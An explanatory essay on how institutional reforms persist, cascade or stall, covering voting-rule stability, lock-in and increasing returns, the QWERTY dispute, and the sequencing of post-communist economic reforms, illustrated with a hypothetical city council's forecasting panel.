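In Barberà and Jackson's model, voters compare a proposed rule with the present one as if the new rule would last. People who have sat on a council for a while instead vote with an eye to what the change will lead to.

The council's vote on its threshold would change if members looked ahead. Suppose the motion for 6 comes first, but everyone expects a motion for 7 if it fails. The five members who prefer 7 now vote against 6, because they know the council would never move from 6 to 7. The two members who like 5 best vote for 6 to prevent 7. The motion for 6 fails with four votes, and the motion for 7 then passes with five. But if just one of the five votes for 6, that motion passes and the threshold stays at 6.

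*Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) presents a general theory of such situations. In its model, each possible arrangement, or "state", determines how well off everyone is and which groups can move to another state. The people in the model are patient and look ahead. Provided that preferences don't run in circles, a state is stable when no group with the power to leave it prefers another stable state. Unstable states don't count as alternatives because people judge them by the stable states they lead to.

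Their main example has an elite, a middle class and three possible constitutions. Under absolutism the elite holds all the power. Under limited monarchy the middle class has more secure rights and invests more, which makes both groups richer. But the middle class also has enough power to bring in democracy, which it likes best and the elite likes least. The elite prefers limited monarchy to absolutism and could introduce it, but refuses because the middle class would then replace it with democracy.

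Some invented numbers show how the elite's choice works. Suppose it gets 5 a year under absolutism, 8 under limited monarchy and 2 under democracy, and that limited monarchy would give way to democracy after one year. Let δ be the weight the elite puts on next year's income relative to this year's. It introduces limited monarchy only if

8 + 2δ/(1 − δ) > 5/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ < 1/2. An elite that cares about next year even half as much as this one has no reason to reform. It turns down an arrangement that both groups prefer, and absolutism survives only because the better alternative is unstable.

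The more likely a first reform is to lead to others, the more reason incumbents have to block it if they expect to lose from the later ones. The council members might all agree that a forecasting panel would save money. But if they also expect a successful panel to recommend an independent body to draw their electoral districts, they may reject the panel, even for forecasts about bus lanes, to protect their seats. Campaigners who present the panel as the first of many reforms would give these members a reason to oppose it.

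The effect depends on which reforms would follow. Incumbents who would gain from the later reforms have an extra reason to support the first, and a long run of further budgeting reforms might not worry anyone on the council. The effect also distorts the historical record, because incumbents will tend to let through the reforms they expect to lead no further. A study of adopted reforms may therefore find little follow-on reform partly because incumbents had already rejected the reforms most likely to produce it.

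### Getting past the fear

Incumbents do sometimes give way, as Britain's Parliament did when it widened the franchise in stages. In the model, they could do so for a few reasons.

A credible stopping point could make the elite willing to reform. If limited monarchy were sure to last, the elite would choose it at once and get 8 a year instead of 5. Even without certainty, a very patient elite with these payoffs would accept if it thought the probability q that limited monarchy would last was above one half, since 8q + 2(1 − q) would then exceed 5.

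A high amendment threshold is one way to supply such a guarantee. The council could set up its panel under a charter clause that limits it to spending projects and can be changed only by a unanimous vote. This entrenchment might make the first reform possible by winning over the nervous members, but it would also rule out the cascade. The guarantee is only as strong as the rule protecting it, as supporters of California's two-thirds requirement found out. The all-or-nothing vote on military base closures avoided the problem in a different way.

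The middle class could also offer to compensate the elite for accepting reform. Suppose the middle class gets 1 a year under absolutism, 4 under limited monarchy and 9 under democracy. If it promised the elite 3 a year under democracy, the elite would have the same 5 a year it has now and the middle class would have 6. Both would be better off than under absolutism, because they would also share the gains from the year of limited monarchy. But once the middle class was in power, it would have no reason to pay.

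Payment in advance would solve that problem, but the middle class could not afford it. If δ is 0.95, the elite gains 3 in the first year and then loses 3 every year after that. Those losses are worth 57 today, so the elite would want at least 54 up front. The change is worth 155 to the middle class, whose income is only 1 a year. Compensation therefore works best when the losses are small or when someone outside the bargain, such as a court or a national government, can enforce a promise to pay later.

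Impatience also makes reform easier to accept. If democracy would arrive only some years after limited monarchy, even a fairly patient elite may accept limited monarchy for the years it would enjoy and leave the later losses to its successors. With δ at 0.95, a delay of 14 years is enough. Similarly, council members in their last term might accept a panel that threatens their successors' seats, and reformers could try to win the same acceptance by delaying the part that threatens seats.

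But impatience can also upset a rule that would otherwise last. Barberà and Jackson's 2002 draft describes eight voters with a self-stable 5-vote rule, under which a proposal fails on a four-to-four split. Lowering the threshold to 4 would let it pass. Two of the proposal's supporters are nearly indifferent between the two thresholds in the long run and would lower the threshold to win today. The other two would gain both now and later. The fifth vote needed to change the rule comes from a voter who opposes the proposal but likes low thresholds enough to accept losing this time. For some degrees of patience, the group replaces the rule even though nobody's general view of voting rules has changed. An impatient group may start reforming more readily but have more trouble keeping what it adopts.

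### Interests and information

In both models people disagree because they want different things. Barberà and Jackson's voters have fixed probabilities of wanting change, and learning about the rules doesn't change how they see a proposal. The elite in the 2012 model fully understands democracy but doesn't want it. The cascade argument instead relies on better judgements changing people's minds.

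Barberà and Jackson draw the contrast themselves using Condorcet's jury theorem, in which all the voters want the correct answer and differ only because each has imperfect information. Better information therefore helps everyone. If each of nine council members has a 60 per cent chance of being right and their errors are independent, a majority will be right 73 per cent of the time. Raising each member's chance to 70 per cent raises the majority's to 90 per cent. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a forecast that all nine read would make their errors less independent. Members of such a council have good reason to adopt the panel and no reason to fear its later recommendations.

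When interests conflict, better information can work against reform. Suppose the elite adopts limited monarchy because it wrongly believes the arrangement has a 70 per cent chance of lasting. An accurate forecast of 10 per cent would have persuaded it not to. A decision process good enough to predict a cascade could therefore prevent one, at least where the people who would lose from the cascade still control the first step. Hanson's betting markets would face the same difficulty if a council could use them, before adopting futarchy, to estimate how many of its present members would keep their seats afterwards.

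The models also simplify in ways that matter for real councils. Barberà and Jackson give every voter equal weight, keep the membership fixed and leave out who sets the agenda. In their model, the choice is between the status quo and a single change, though most reforms have details that people can bargain over. In both models, people know how they stand to gain or lose, but in practice reformers and their opponents are often unsure who the winners will be. Voters or social groups hold the power to amend, so the models don't cover amendment by an outside administrator or, one day, an AI system.

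Most real bodies fit both the jury model and the interest models to some degree, and which fits better depends on the question before them. The council, for example, is a jury when it considers the bus lane but something like the elite when it considers its own districts. An engineering committee choosing how often to inspect bridges is close to Condorcet's jury. So is a company whose owners all want a higher share price, at least until the proposal concerns who sits on the board. Parliaments deciding who may vote, and European Union member states deciding which matters need unanimity, are much closer to the interest models, since everyone can work out roughly who will win more often under the new rule.

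Researchers should be able to check how much of a real vote on rules is explained by interests. Barberà and Jackson suggest looking at the United States Senate, where ending a debate effectively takes 60 of 100 votes. Senators who have voted for change more often than their colleagues should oppose any proposal to raise that number. If their past votes predicted little about their votes on such a proposal, it would be more plausible that senators can learn which rules work better.

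## Why institutions persist once adopted

A high voting threshold can persist because its opponents lack the votes to change it. But five of the nine council members could abolish the forecasting panel at any meeting. After ten years they might still keep it, even if they would choose something else if they were starting from scratch. The usual explanation is increasing returns, in which an arrangement becomes more valuable relative to its alternatives as more people use it.

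### Where increasing returns come from

Pierson borrows four sources of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur, who identified them in the spread of new technologies. All four could apply to the panel.

The simplest reason is the cost of setting up a replacement. Suppose the city spent $400,000 recruiting the panel and building its database, and now spends $100,000 a year to run it. A rival method would do the same job for $80,000 a year but also cost $400,000 to set up. A city with neither would choose the rival, but one that already had the panel would need 20 years to recover the cost of switching. The council can keep the panel and still follow economists' usual advice to ignore money already spent, because the panel's database remains useful and the rival doesn't have one yet.

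Learning widens the gap between an adopted process and its rivals. The panel's staff find out which departments underestimate their costs, and council members get better at reading forecasts. A rival that was just as good in the first year may look worse by the tenth, only because nobody has practised using it.

Coordination matters when an arrangement's value depends on how many others use it. For example, city departments start recording their spending in the panel's categories, and contractors write their bids to match. A department that changed its categories on its own would only make its work harder.

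Expectations can then be self-fulfilling. Analysts will train in the panel's methods if they think the panel will last, and having trained analysts helps it last. A rumour that the next council will abolish the panel could discourage analysts from training and so make the panel less likely to survive.

The economic historian Paul David thought institutions were especially prone to this kind of persistence. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'*, David (1994) compared the channels and codes an organization uses for information to long-lasting capital equipment. He also argued that shared experience lets people form matching expectations and coordinate without central direction. Replacing the panel would mean replacing some of these codes and shared expectations as well as its staff.

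### How early luck can settle the outcome

Pierson illustrates increasing returns with an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The balls could stand for cities, red for those with a forecasting panel and black for those with a citizens' assembly. Each new city would then copy an earlier one picked at random.

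Here is how one run might begin. The last column gives the chance that red will have the majority in the long run.

| Ball drawn | Red balls | Black balls | Chance that the next draw is red | Chance of a long-run red majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Red | 2 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| Red | 3 | 1 | 75% | 88% |
| Black | 3 | 2 | 60% | 69% |
| Red | 4 | 2 | 67% | 81% |

At the start, every long-run share of red from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. The first draw moves the expected share by 17 percentage points. Once the urn holds 67 red balls and 33 black ones, another draw moves the expected share by less than one point, and the final share will very probably be within ten points of 67 per cent. The share settles in every run of the experiment, but at a different value each time.

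Someone who wanted more panels would therefore do best to act early. Adding one red ball at the start raises the expected share from 50 to 67 per cent, while adding one when the urn holds 100 balls raises it only from 67 to 67.3. The order of the draws makes no difference in itself, because red, red, black, red leaves the same balls in the urn as black, red, red, red. So the urn's history matters, but the urn is not path dependent by Page's stricter standard.

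This urn also does not usually end up with almost all its balls the same colour. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, noted that one colour's share is certain to approach 100 per cent in a more general version with unbounded increasing returns. For example, suppose the chance of drawing each colour were proportional to the square of its number of balls. With four red balls and two black, the next draw would be red 80 per cent of the time instead of 67, and eventually every draw would be the same colour.

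Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, showed how this could happen when people choose for good reasons instead of copying at random. His model has two technologies, A and B, and two equally common types of adopter, R and S, who arrive in random order. If n_A and n_B are the numbers who have already chosen each technology, the payoffs are:

| | Choosing A | Choosing B |
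|---|---|---|
| R adopter | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S adopter | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

At first, R adopters prefer A and S adopters prefer B. With increasing returns, r and s are positive, so each adoption makes a technology more attractive to the next person. An S adopter will give up B for A once

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s

Suppose the adopters are cities, A is a panel and B is an assembly. Each city gets 10 from its natural favourite and 5 from the other, plus 2 for every city that has already made the same choice. The right-hand side is then 5/2, so a lead of three is enough. If the first five cities are of types R, S, R, R and R, there will be four panels and one assembly. The next S city would get 12 from an assembly and 13 from a panel, so it chooses the panel, as does every city after it.

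With these numbers, one side gets a lead of three after nine cities on average, and has a one in four chance of getting it after only three. An observer who knew every city's preferences, but not the order in which they would choose, couldn't predict which side would win.

A larger lead also makes the outcome more expensive to change. When panels are three ahead, the next S city would need a subsidy of just over 1 to choose an assembly. When they are 50 ahead, it would need more than 95. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies may do little to shift an economy that has locked in to a technology, and that this technology need not be the efficient one.

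If returns diminish instead, luck matters much less. For example, each new panel might make it harder for the next city to hire good forecasters. Panels then become less attractive as more cities adopt them, so some cities choose assemblies, and the two end up sharing the market in proportions the observer could have predicted. Whether early choices have lasting effects therefore depends on whether increasing or diminishing returns are stronger, and nobody has measured this for most institutions.

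### The dispute over the keyboard

David's 1985 article used the QWERTY keyboard as a real example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes invented the typewriter that Remington began making in 1873, and he had rearranged its keys to stop the typebars from jamming. By 1880 there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and competitors were designing typewriters that prevented jams in other ways.

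Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its early users learned it on Remington's QWERTY layout. Offices then wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that offices had. Building a machine with a different layout was becoming cheap, but retraining a typist was still expensive, so the main rival manufacturers began offering QWERTY too between 1895 and 1905.

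David argued that the industry had chosen "the wrong system". His main evidence was a wartime US Navy experiment, which apparently showed that faster typing on a keyboard layout patented by August Dvorak would repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), two other economists, Liebowitz and Margolis, found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They wrote in *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996) that many libraries had failed to find a copy of the Navy study before they located one at an organization that promoted the Dvorak keyboard.

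In the Navy study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards and sped up by 75 per cent, while 18 who had more training on QWERTY improved by 28 per cent. But these gains were not comparable, because the Navy measured them differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but compared the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough by itself to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. They also cite a report that Dvorak, who owned the patent, ran the experiment himself.

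In a later, more careful government study, ten typists trained on the Dvorak layout for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY typists improved faster.

This evidence refutes the ten-day claim, but it doesn't fully settle which layout a beginner should learn. The government study was small and tested people who already knew QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis report that studies of hand and finger movements found differences of only a few percentage points. A difference that small would rarely justify retraining, though a beginner might still want the better layout. They add that few people switch layouts even on computers, where switching requires only retraining. But David's theory also predicts this, because he thought typists' training held the standard in place.

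David's explanation of how the industry came to share one layout is therefore better supported than his claim that the layout was a costly mistake. Increasing returns can keep a good standard in place as easily as a bad one.

### Harmless persistence and costly lock-in

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three situations that people often group together. An early choice may last and do no harm because it was as good as any other. It may turn out to be worse than an alternative that nobody could have known was better at the time. Or people may have known of a better option that was worth its cost and failed to take it. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that only the last is a real failure, and that economists had made it seem common by citing examples of the other two.

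The panel could fit any of these descriptions. If the rival method costs $80,000 a year to run, switching saves $20,000 a year, or $200,000 over ten years. Switching costs $400,000, so the city is right to keep the panel, even though it wouldn't choose it if it were starting now. This counts as lock-in, but keeping the panel isn't wasteful. If the council set up the panel before anyone had invented the rival method, that decision wasn't a mistake either.

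Now suppose the rival costs only $40,000 a year. Switching would save $600,000 over ten years, which is $200,000 more than the switch itself costs. A council that knows this and keeps the panel is wasting money. To show that an institution is locked in at a real cost, a critic has to compare the savings from switching with the cost of the change. Showing that the institution is old, or that a better one exists in theory, isn't enough.

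Liebowitz and Margolis thought markets usually avoid the costly kind of lock-in. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, but B becomes better once it has enough users. Everyone chooses A, so B never gets those users. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that anyone who owned B and knew it would become better could sell it cheaply to the first users and recover the loss from later ones.

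They also pointed out that an early lead often doesn't last. Sony's Betamax had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS machines, which could record for longer, went on sale in 1977 and outsold Betamax within months.

This argument is much weaker for institutions. Nobody owns the idea of a citizens' assembly, so nobody can pay the first few cities to try one and recover the money by charging later adopters. Pierson makes this objection and adds that the markets Liebowitz and Margolis rely on already depend on institutions such as property rights and patents.

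### Why politics may be stickier than markets

Pierson gives several reasons to expect increasing returns to be more common and harder to overcome in politics than in markets. Someone with a bad employer can look for another job, and someone with a better product can start selling it. But a resident who dislikes a council's procedures has to persuade other people to change them, and many will wait for someone else to do the work. Until the procedures change, they bind everyone, including those who voted against them.

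Mistakes are also harder to see in politics than in business. A company that chooses badly loses money, and competitors take its customers. The council has no competitor, and if a bus lane works poorly, people can blame the forecast, the contractor or the economy. Pierson argues that people tend to accept evidence that fits what they already believe about politics and ignore the rest, so they may learn little even from a clear failure.

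Elections shorten the time over which politicians weigh costs and benefits. If council members face the voters in two years, the cheaper rival will have cost $400,000 and saved $120,000 by then, and the remaining savings will come under someone else. Pierson quotes Ronald Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 refused to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem in [the year] 2010".

People with political power can also change the rules to gain more of it, and the winners from a partial reform may use that power to block the rest. Those who expect to lose power may also make rules hard to change, for example by designing an agency that even they can't control, so that their opponents can't control it later.

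Pierson cites as evidence the political scientist Theda Skocpol's study of large American voluntary associations. Of 40 founded before 1900 that at some point enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population, 19 stayed above that level for at least five decades, and ten were still above it at the end of the 1990s. This shows that large organizations can last through great social change. The study is weaker evidence for increasing returns, because it left out associations that never grew large and because some survivors may just have kept offering what people wanted.

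Governments also have one advantage over markets in escaping lock-in because they can order everyone to change at once. Pierson's example is Britain's shift to the metric system, which individual firms would have struggled to coordinate. He considers it a modest exception because switching was fairly cheap and the main difficulty was getting everyone to move together. A city could similarly tell all its departments to adopt new spending categories on the same day. That would solve the coordination problem, but staff would still have to learn the categories.

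### Reinforcement and reaction

Increasing returns are only one way an early event can shape later ones. The sociologist James Mahoney, quoted in *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), distinguishes self-reinforcing sequences, which form an institutional pattern and keep reproducing it, from reactive sequences, in which each event causes the next.

The blog post's example of persistence is the American Interstate highway programme, which favoured cars over trains in the 1950s and so made it hard to create a financially viable passenger rail system later. That fits the self-reinforcing kind. A reactive sequence might begin when the council's panel publishes an unfavourable forecast for a popular stadium. The developer sues, the court orders the city to publish its data, and a newspaper uses the data to expose waste in road contracts. The council then reforms its contracts. This chain doesn't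 depend on the panel becoming more entrenched, and the council could have abolished the panel before the newspaper published its story.

A reform cascade looks more like a reactive sequence than a self-reinforcing one, because each reform has to cause a different one. But backlash also looks like a reactive sequence. The developer might have paid for an election campaign instead of a lawsuit. A reformer who knows that each event will provoke another still can't tell which way they will go, whereas under increasing returns the reformer can at least expect more of the same.

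Mahoney also uses "path dependence" more narrowly than most writers. For him, the first event must be contingent, meaning that earlier conditions can't explain it, and what follows must be fairly deterministic. A panel that the council adopted for obvious reasons after a budget scandal wouldn't qualify, however long it lasted. This restriction helps historians identify turning points, but it matters less to reformers, who need to know whether the panel will last and what it will lead to.

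### Change behind a stable surface

Some scholars object that theories of increasing returns make institutions look more fixed than they are. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen, in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), and Mahoney and Thelen, in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), argue that institutions often change a great deal without a dramatic break, through processes such as layering, drift and conversion.

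Layering means adding new rules beside the old ones until the old ones work differently. The council could leave the panel alone but set up a residents' committee to choose which proposals it examines. Drift happens when the rules stay the same while circumstances change. A minimum wage fixed in dollars loses value as prices rise, so its opponents can weaken it just by blocking increases. Conversion means using existing rules for a new purpose. A new majority might keep the panel, which was meant to improve decisions, but use it to delay every proposal they dislike. Mahoney and Thelen's opening example is the British House of Lords, which survived the arrival of democracy though its role in politics changed greatly.

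These cases make it harder to say that an institution has persisted. After 20 years the panel might have the same name, charter and budget but do almost nothing that its founders wanted. The organization would have survived, but it would be wrong to count it as a lasting reform of the decision process.

The objection doesn't refute the theory of increasing returns, however. People often add to an institution because it is too hard to replace, so layering can be a result of lock-in. Reformers who can't get rid of the panel may still be able to add to it.

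### How long constitutions last

National constitutions are a useful test of these ideas because their drafters usually try to make them hard to change. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton collected data on constitutions since 1789. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), their book based on these data, puts a constitution's life expectancy at about 19 years. A constitution's life ends in their data when a country replaces or suspends it, but not when the country amends it.

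Constitutions are surprisingly short-lived, and many countries have gone through several. If formal barriers and increasing returns were enough to preserve an institution, constitutions should be among the longest-lasting. But a rule that requires a two-thirds vote for amendments offers little protection against a coup, or against a popular government that calls a convention to write a new constitution.

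Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions tend to last longer if they involve more of the country's important groups, are easier to amend, and go into more detail. They argue that groups with a stake in a constitution will defend it. Amendment lets a country fix a problem without replacing the whole constitution. Detail may help because the parties have to settle more of their disagreements at the outset and then have more invested in the result. The United States Constitution has lasted despite being short and very hard to amend, although judges have adapted it by reinterpreting it.

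These patterns come from comparing countries, not from an experiment, and a country whose main groups already trust each other may find it easier both to write an inclusive constitution and to keep it. Even so, the finding about amendments suggests a risk in protecting a first reform by making it hard to change. A charter clause that only a unanimous council can alter might protect the panel from a hostile majority for a few years, but then give a frustrated council a reason to replace the whole charter.

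### Complements and rivals

Increasing returns give the council reasons to keep its panel, but they make another reform more attractive only if the panel adds to that reform's value. The economic historian Douglass North, whose work Pierson builds on, thought increasing returns were strongest where one institution adds to the value of another. An institution encourages people to form organizations suited to it, and those organizations may need further institutions. The results can be good or bad. In North's example, people will invest in becoming good pirates if the rules reward piracy.

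Pierson uses the same idea to explain why rich countries have kept very different economic systems despite international competition. The political scientists Peter Hall and David Soskice had argued that a country's economic institutions work better alongside others of a particular kind. A country that replaced just one might therefore lose some of the benefit of the rest.

Suppose someone proposes that the council keep a public register of what every project finally costs. The register would cost $30,000 a year to run. Without the panel, it would save the city $20,000 a year, so the council would be right to reject it. If the panel were already in place, it could use the register to correct its forecasts, which would raise the savings to $45,000 a year, so the first reform would make the register worth adopting.

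A citizens' assembly, by contrast, may not be worth adopting once a city has an experienced panel. Suppose an assembly would cost $90,000 a year and give a city without a panel $150,000 worth of good advice, a net gain of $60,000. The panel's net gain is only $30,000 in its first year, so the city would have done better to start with the assembly. But by the tenth year, practice has raised the panel's net gain to $70,000, so replacing it with a new assembly looks like a loss even before counting the cost of the change. Running both wouldn't help if the assembly mostly repeated the panel's advice and added only $50,000 worth of its own for its $90,000.

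Adopting the register puts the assembly further behind. The panel and the register together produce a net gain of $85,000, so the panel's lead over a new assembly grows from $10,000 to $25,000. An assembly with ten years of practice might have beaten them both, but the council cannot learn this from its own experience.

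## How the order of reforms helps or blocks later ones

The council's public register was worth adopting only once there was a panel to use it. An earlier reform can also affect the vote on a later one without changing the later one's value. It may show people how they personally would fare under the later one, or give somebody an income that the later one would take away. Economists worked out much of the theory in the 1990s, when formerly communist countries had to decide in what order to free prices, sell state firms and write commercial law.

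### Voting without knowing who will gain

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed how voters who all reason correctly can reject a reform that most of them would be glad to have. Here is their argument with simple numbers. Suppose 100 people vote on cutting a country's tariffs. The 49 who work in export industries will each gain 1 for certain. Of the 51 who work in protected industries, 11 will find better-paid work and gain 1, while 40 will lose 1. Everyone knows these totals, but none of the 51 knows which group he or she will end up in. Each of them therefore expects

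(11 × 1 − 40 × 1)/51 ≈ −0.57

and votes no, so the cut fails by 51 votes to 49. If someone had imposed it anyway, 60 people would have gained and would have voted to keep it.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that makes most of them worse off. Suppose 10 voters will surely gain 1, and of the other 90, 30 will gain 3 and 60 will lose 1, but nobody knows which. Each of the 90 expects to gain 0.33, so the reform passes unanimously. This mistake is easier to correct than a mistaken rejection, because the 60 find out that they are worse off and can repeal the reform at the next vote. After a rejection, nobody learns who would have gained, so the same 51 people will vote no again. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty favours the status quo.

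Authoritarian governments opened up trade in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, in Chile in the 1970s and in Turkey in the 1980s. Each time, business opposed the change and later became its strongest defender. But all these reforms lasted, so they can't show how often an imposed reform stays unpopular.

The 40 losers would find it hard to believe a promise of compensation, because the 60 winners would have no reason to pay once the cut was in place. The middle class is in the same position in its bargain with the elite.

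A forecasting panel might do more good here. If it could convince two of the 11 hidden winners that they would gain, the cut would pass with 51 votes. So a better decision process can make a later reform easier without changing what anyone wants. The same panel would also stop the other reform by telling 60 people that they would lose.

*Resistance to Reform* (2004), a later comment with the same main title, argues that adopted reforms are more secure than Fernandez and Rodrik suggest. A tariff cut gives people a reason to move into the industries that benefit, and those who have moved will vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it at the start with full information. Suppose 60 of 100 voters would rather the cut had never happened, but 15 of those 60 have since retrained for export jobs. They would lose their new wages if the cut were repealed, so they vote to keep it, and it survives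 by 55 votes to 45. A reform can therefore survive a vote without having made most people better off.

### A trial that people can undo

Voters may also be unsure whether a reform will work. In *The Design of Reform Packages Under Uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland (1995) modelled this problem in the context of Eastern Europe's transition and found that a government may be able to start reforming in stages when it couldn't introduce all the reforms at once.

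A simplified example shows why. A full package of reforms will leave the typical voter either 4 better off or 6 worse off, with equal chances. On average it is worth −1, so voters refuse it. Now suppose the government can offer a trial stage that costs 0.5 and reveals which result to expect. If the news is good, voters complete the package and get 4. If the news is bad, they go back to where they started. When going back is free, the trial is worth

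½ × 4 + ½ × 0 − 0.5 = 1.5

and voters accept it.

Reversing a reform usually costs something. A government that has sold a firm has to buy it back, and the officials it dismissed have found other jobs. If reversal costs c, the trial is worth 1.5 − c/2, which falls to zero when c is 3. Above that, voters refuse the trial as well. If c is more than 6, they would rather live with the bad result than pay to undo it, so what they learn from the trial is no use to them.

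A reform that is hard to undo is also harder to start, which complicates the advice to entrench a good reform early. A charter clause that protects the forecasting panel from abolition would lose the votes of members who doubt the panel will work, because they want an easy way out. Members who fear what the panel might lead to want a barrier against later steps. A reformer who confuses the two groups could write a clause that loses the votes of both.

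The trial also has to be informative. Suppose the reform can be reversed without loss, but the trial's result is sometimes wrong and voters act on it either way. With the same payoffs, the result has to be right at least 70 per cent of the time for the trial to be worth running. A council can probably learn that much about a bus lane from a few months of traffic counts. A few months would probably reveal less about a new way of electing the council, since candidates and voters would still be getting used to it.

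Galiani, Torre and Torrens, who model international organizations that promote reform, similarly warn that deliberately making reforms harder to reverse is risky, because some reversals happen anyway and then do more damage. They suggest that these organizations also consider "defensive funding", which would help a government keep a reform when a shock turns people against it.

Reforms may become harder to reverse without any deliberate effort to protect them. Dewatripont and Roland found that gradual reform can end up harder to reverse because it may bring a strong response from investors. This would suit a reformer, because reversal would be easy while people are still learning about the reform and become difficult only after they have decided to keep it.

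### Pressure to finish

Some reforms work only in combination. Roland (2001), in *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics*, explains that a country that has adopted only one of two complementary reforms must either adopt the other or reverse the first, and that reformers can use this.

Suppose freeing prices turns out to give the typical voter a gain of 3, but the gain can't last unless the government also breaks up the state monopolies, which will give that voter a loss of 2. Nobody would vote for the break-up alone. Once voters have seen the gain from free prices, however, they will accept the break-up, because completing both reforms leaves them with a net gain of 1 and refusing would mean losing both. If the break-up had come first, they would have felt the loss before seeing any sign of a gain, and they might well have reversed it. Roland advises beginning with the reforms most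 likely to bring a majority good news.

This mechanism can produce a reform cascade, because the first reform raises the chance of a second that voters would otherwise have refused. But the pressure lasts only until the package is complete, and the argument gives no reason to expect further reforms after that. The pressure also works only if people value the first reform enough. If free prices had been worth 1 instead of 3, voters would have reversed the first reform.

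Roland notes an inconsistency in the case for carrying out all reforms at once. Its supporters say that reforms depend on each other, which suggests that a partial reform can't last, but they also say that a partial reform may stall the whole process. Both claims can be true only if a partial reform that is bad for most people benefits someone with the power to preserve it.

### Winners who stop halfway

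The political scientist Joel Hellman found that in formerly communist countries, people who profited from early reforms often tried to block later ones. Most economists and political scientists had expected the opposition to come from the losers. They thought reform would bring unemployment and higher prices before growth, a pattern they called the J-curve, and that voters would punish the reformers before the benefits arrived. Many concluded that a reforming government needed protection from the electorate for a few years.

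Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, argued that the more serious opposition came from people who had already profited from reform. When a government freed foreign trade but kept domestic prices low, the managers of state firms could buy subsidized oil at home and sell it abroad at the world price. To use invented figures, a manager who bought a barrel for $3 at home and sold it for $18 abroad made $15. Freeing domestic prices would have ended that profit. Commercial bankers who profited from distorted financial markets opposed measures to bring down inflation, and local officials kept new firms out of their regions to protect monopolies whose profits they shared. All these groups wanted to stop further reform without returning to communism.

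To test the idea, Hellman used World Bank ratings to divide the countries unaffected by war into four groups, according to how far they had freed prices, trade and private business. He then compared changes in inequality and output across the groups. The Gini coefficient in the table is a standard measure of income inequality.

| Extent of reform | Average rise in the Gini coefficient, 1987–88 to 1993–94 | Average fall in GDP from its 1989 level by 1994 |
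|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 18% | 19% |
| High intermediate | 43% | 35% |
| Low intermediate | 53% | 43% |
| Slow | 30% | 28% |

The countries in the middle did worst on both measures and had the most uneven reforms. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development rated each country from 1 to 4 on nine kinds of reform, including privatization, banking and competition policy, and the middle countries' ratings varied most from one kind to another. In Russia, inequality doubled and the richest fifth's share of income rose by 20 percentage points.

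The political record didn't fit the J-curve either. By the end of 1995, the countries in the top two groups had changed their chief executive between three and four times on average, while those in the bottom two had averaged no more than one change. Voters removed reforming governments in six of the more advanced countries, including Poland and Hungary, yet the World Bank's ratings showed only two small reversals across all the countries between 1989 and 1994. Reform had also gone further in countries with more political rights (a correlation of 0.78) and in those with broader governing coalitions (0.72). Hellman argues that this is because elections and coalitions give the losers a voice, which makes it harder for a few winners to keep the economy only partly reformed.

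His figures are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, and he says the data on inequality and changes of government can't support causal claims. He had no direct measure of the winners' power, so he inferred it from how open politics was. Countries with stronger ties to Western Europe may have found both democracy and market reform easier. A scale that runs only from 1 to 4 would also produce part of the pattern of uneven ratings, because a country near the bottom on everything can't have ratings that vary much.

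The output figures are also open to dispute. Communist statistics overstated production, so part of the measured collapse was the disappearance of goods nobody had wanted. Hellman acknowledges that the economists Åslund, Boone and Johnson found no direct link between the extent of reform and the fall in output after they allowed for other differences between countries. But they hadn't tested whether countries with intermediate levels of reform did worst.

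Political polarization could produce a similar pattern even if early winners don't block later reforms. If the main parties disagree sharply about the economy, businesses may expect the next election to overturn current policy. They then have reason to take quick profits instead of investing, and each new government leaves its predecessor's reforms unfinished. If this explanation is right, giving the losers more say might not help and could make policy less predictable.

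Hellman's examples of bankers and managers who blocked particular measures are harder to explain away than his averages, and they make it quite likely that early winners stopped some reforms. It is much less certain how much of the difference between countries these winners account for.

### All at once or in stages

These arguments contributed to a long dispute over how fast the formerly communist countries should have moved. Roland describes two broad views. Those who favoured speed thought that economists already knew which reforms would work, and that governments should push them through while the old regime's supporters were in disarray. New private owners would then defend the changes. The other side thought that nobody could be sure how a whole economy would respond, so governments should experiment, build support and remain able to reverse mistakes. Hurrying to make reforms irreversible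 might lock in a bad result.

Rapid and gradual reform have both had successes. The Cato Institute reviewed more than 25 years of evidence and found that early, rapid reformers far outperformed gradual ones in income per head and on the United Nations' Human Development Index, and had shorter recessions. Roland's main example of successful gradual reform is China, which grew for two decades while Russia's economy shrank.

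Neither comparison is strong evidence, because countries didn't choose their speed of reform at random. A country that already had capable officials and broad agreement on joining the West could reform quickly, and would probably have done well at a slower pace too. China had a mainly rural economy when its reforms began, and its ruling party stayed in power.

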